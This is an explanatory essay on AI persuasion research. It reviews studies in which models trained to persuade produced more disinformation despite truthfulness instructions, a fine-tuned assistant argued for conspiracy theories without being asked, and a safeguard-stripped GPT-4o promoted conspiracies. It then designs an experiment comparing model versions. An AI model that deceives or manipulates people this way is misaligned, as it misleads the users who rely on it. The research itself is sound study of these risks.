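El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini. One method trained each model on the messages the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the messages, so comparing the two methods is a small test of whether learning about people makes a model more persuasive.

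Both methods made the models slightly more persuasive. Against the original models, messages from the first method won about 53% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the task, and messages from the second won about 53% to 55%. Both methods also tended to make the models less honest, despite instructions to stay truthful. For example, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with the second method. However, the other model's posts became more accurate, and most of the rates were low in absolute terms.

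Training can also make a model more inclined to persuade without being asked. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Persuasion*, fine-tuned a small Qwen assistant on about a thousand arguments on harmless subjects, after removing the deceptive ones. They then gave the model a claim and a user who disagreed with it, but no instruction to persuade. The model argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%. On plainly harmful claims, such as a call to kidnap someone's relative, the rate rose from 0% to 4%. The researchers counted attempts to persuade and did not measure whether they would change anyone's mind.

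All three experiments used small models, and two involved training that a developer would have to choose to do. But companies have reasons to choose it, since a shop would like its chatbot to sell more. Tests on a base model wouldn't show the effects of that training. Tests on a helpful-only model might not either, if the developer built it before adding the sales training.

### An experiment with four versions

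One experiment could largely settle which version of a given model is most persuasive. Researchers would randomly assign people to talk with the model's base, helpful-only, deployed or persuasion-tuned version, or to have a neutral conversation. Every version would argue for the same positions. Participants would rate their beliefs before the conversation, immediately after it and perhaps a month later.

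The versions would need the same tools and the same limits on length and speed. Otherwise, the wordiest version might be more persuasive only because it makes more claims. Speed is easy to control, because the software can delay each reply. Length is harder to control because models may not follow word limits closely. In the comparison with debaters, they followed them only loosely, so Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted the target every day until the average length was right.

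Matching the versions in this way isolates the quality of what they write, but it removes the advantage that makes AI so persuasive in practice. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison without the limits. The matched round would help show whether post-training hides useful knowledge of people, and the unlimited round would show how persuasive each version could be in use.

The base model is awkward to include because it handles conversation poorly. Light chat training would help, but the model would then no longer be a pure base model. A fair compromise is to test it with and without this training and report both results.

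Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The levers study covers part of it by comparing open Llama models that had the same chat training, with and without persuasion training afterward. The closest comparison of a finished model with one stripped of its safeguards is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. A version retrained to remove its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points, compared with 11.9 points for the standard version.

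That difference could be chance, and the two groups were recruited in separate rounds, so the comparison wasn't randomised. It also provides little evidence about models that refuse, because standard GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the retrained version, so the retraining had hardly any refusals to remove. In a later experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by about 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. For a model like GPT-5.2, the results with and without safeguards might be very different.

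### How many people it would take

The number of people needed for each version is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two versions takes about 2,450 people per version.

Measuring beliefs beforehand reduces the sample needed. If starting beliefs correlate 0.8 with final ones, they account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation, so the researchers need only 36% as many people, or about 880 per version. The comparison with experts supports this estimate, because it had about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders and its margins were accurate to about 1.5 points either way.

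Four versions would therefore take about 3,500 people, plus a control group. A strict correction for comparing all six pairs of versions would raise the number to about 1,360 people per version. The cost would still be modest for an AI company. At £12 an hour for 20 minutes each, 3,500 participants would cost about £14,000 before fees, and a second round without the limits would double that.

A sample of this size could detect a gain like the one from message selection in open models, but it would probably miss the half-point that a base model's better predictions might add over a conversation. Detecting that would take about 14,000 people per version. If the smaller experiment detected no difference, any advantage of the base model would probably be under about 2 points, which may be all a developer needs to know.

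### Ethical limits and simulated people

The experiment would expose people to versions that may lie, insult them or say something dangerous. Researchers can choose mild subjects, screen messages and correct false claims afterwards. Corrections can work well. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues used a second conversation to rebut its claims, and average belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. But this correction came immediately after a single conversation, and weeks of manipulation or an attachment to a chatbot may be harder to undo.

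The researchers also chose not to have people publish conspiracy theories, and asked them to write mock posts instead. Researchers would have to estimate the risk of the most harmful kinds of persuasion from milder cases, and the version of a model that argues best about housing policy may not be the best at fraud.

The data from the four-version experiment would also need protection, because it would include thousands of records of which conversations changed people's minds. Such records could help someone train a persuasive model, which is partly why AISI did not allow the release of most transcripts from the expert comparison.

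Testing on simulated participants avoids harming real people, but it can give the wrong result. A tester who relied on the rational program in the policy game would have concluded that o3 could hardly persuade anyone, yet o3 won about half its games against people playing the same role. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, language models consistently underestimated how far real people's beliefs moved, so using them as participants might make every version look safer than it is. It could also favour some versions over others, because an assistant playing the target may respond well to the kind of message assistants write but not to the kind that would work on a bored or angry person.

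Simulated participants sometimes respond as real people do. In the sales task, simulated customers preferred the product descriptions written by one of the models El and Zou trained over those of its original version in about 56% of comparisons, and real people also preferred them 56% of the time. But that was one model on one easy task, in which people only had to say which of two descriptions made them more likely to buy. Simulated participants are good enough to weed out ineffective prompts before a study, but comparing versions of a model requires real people.
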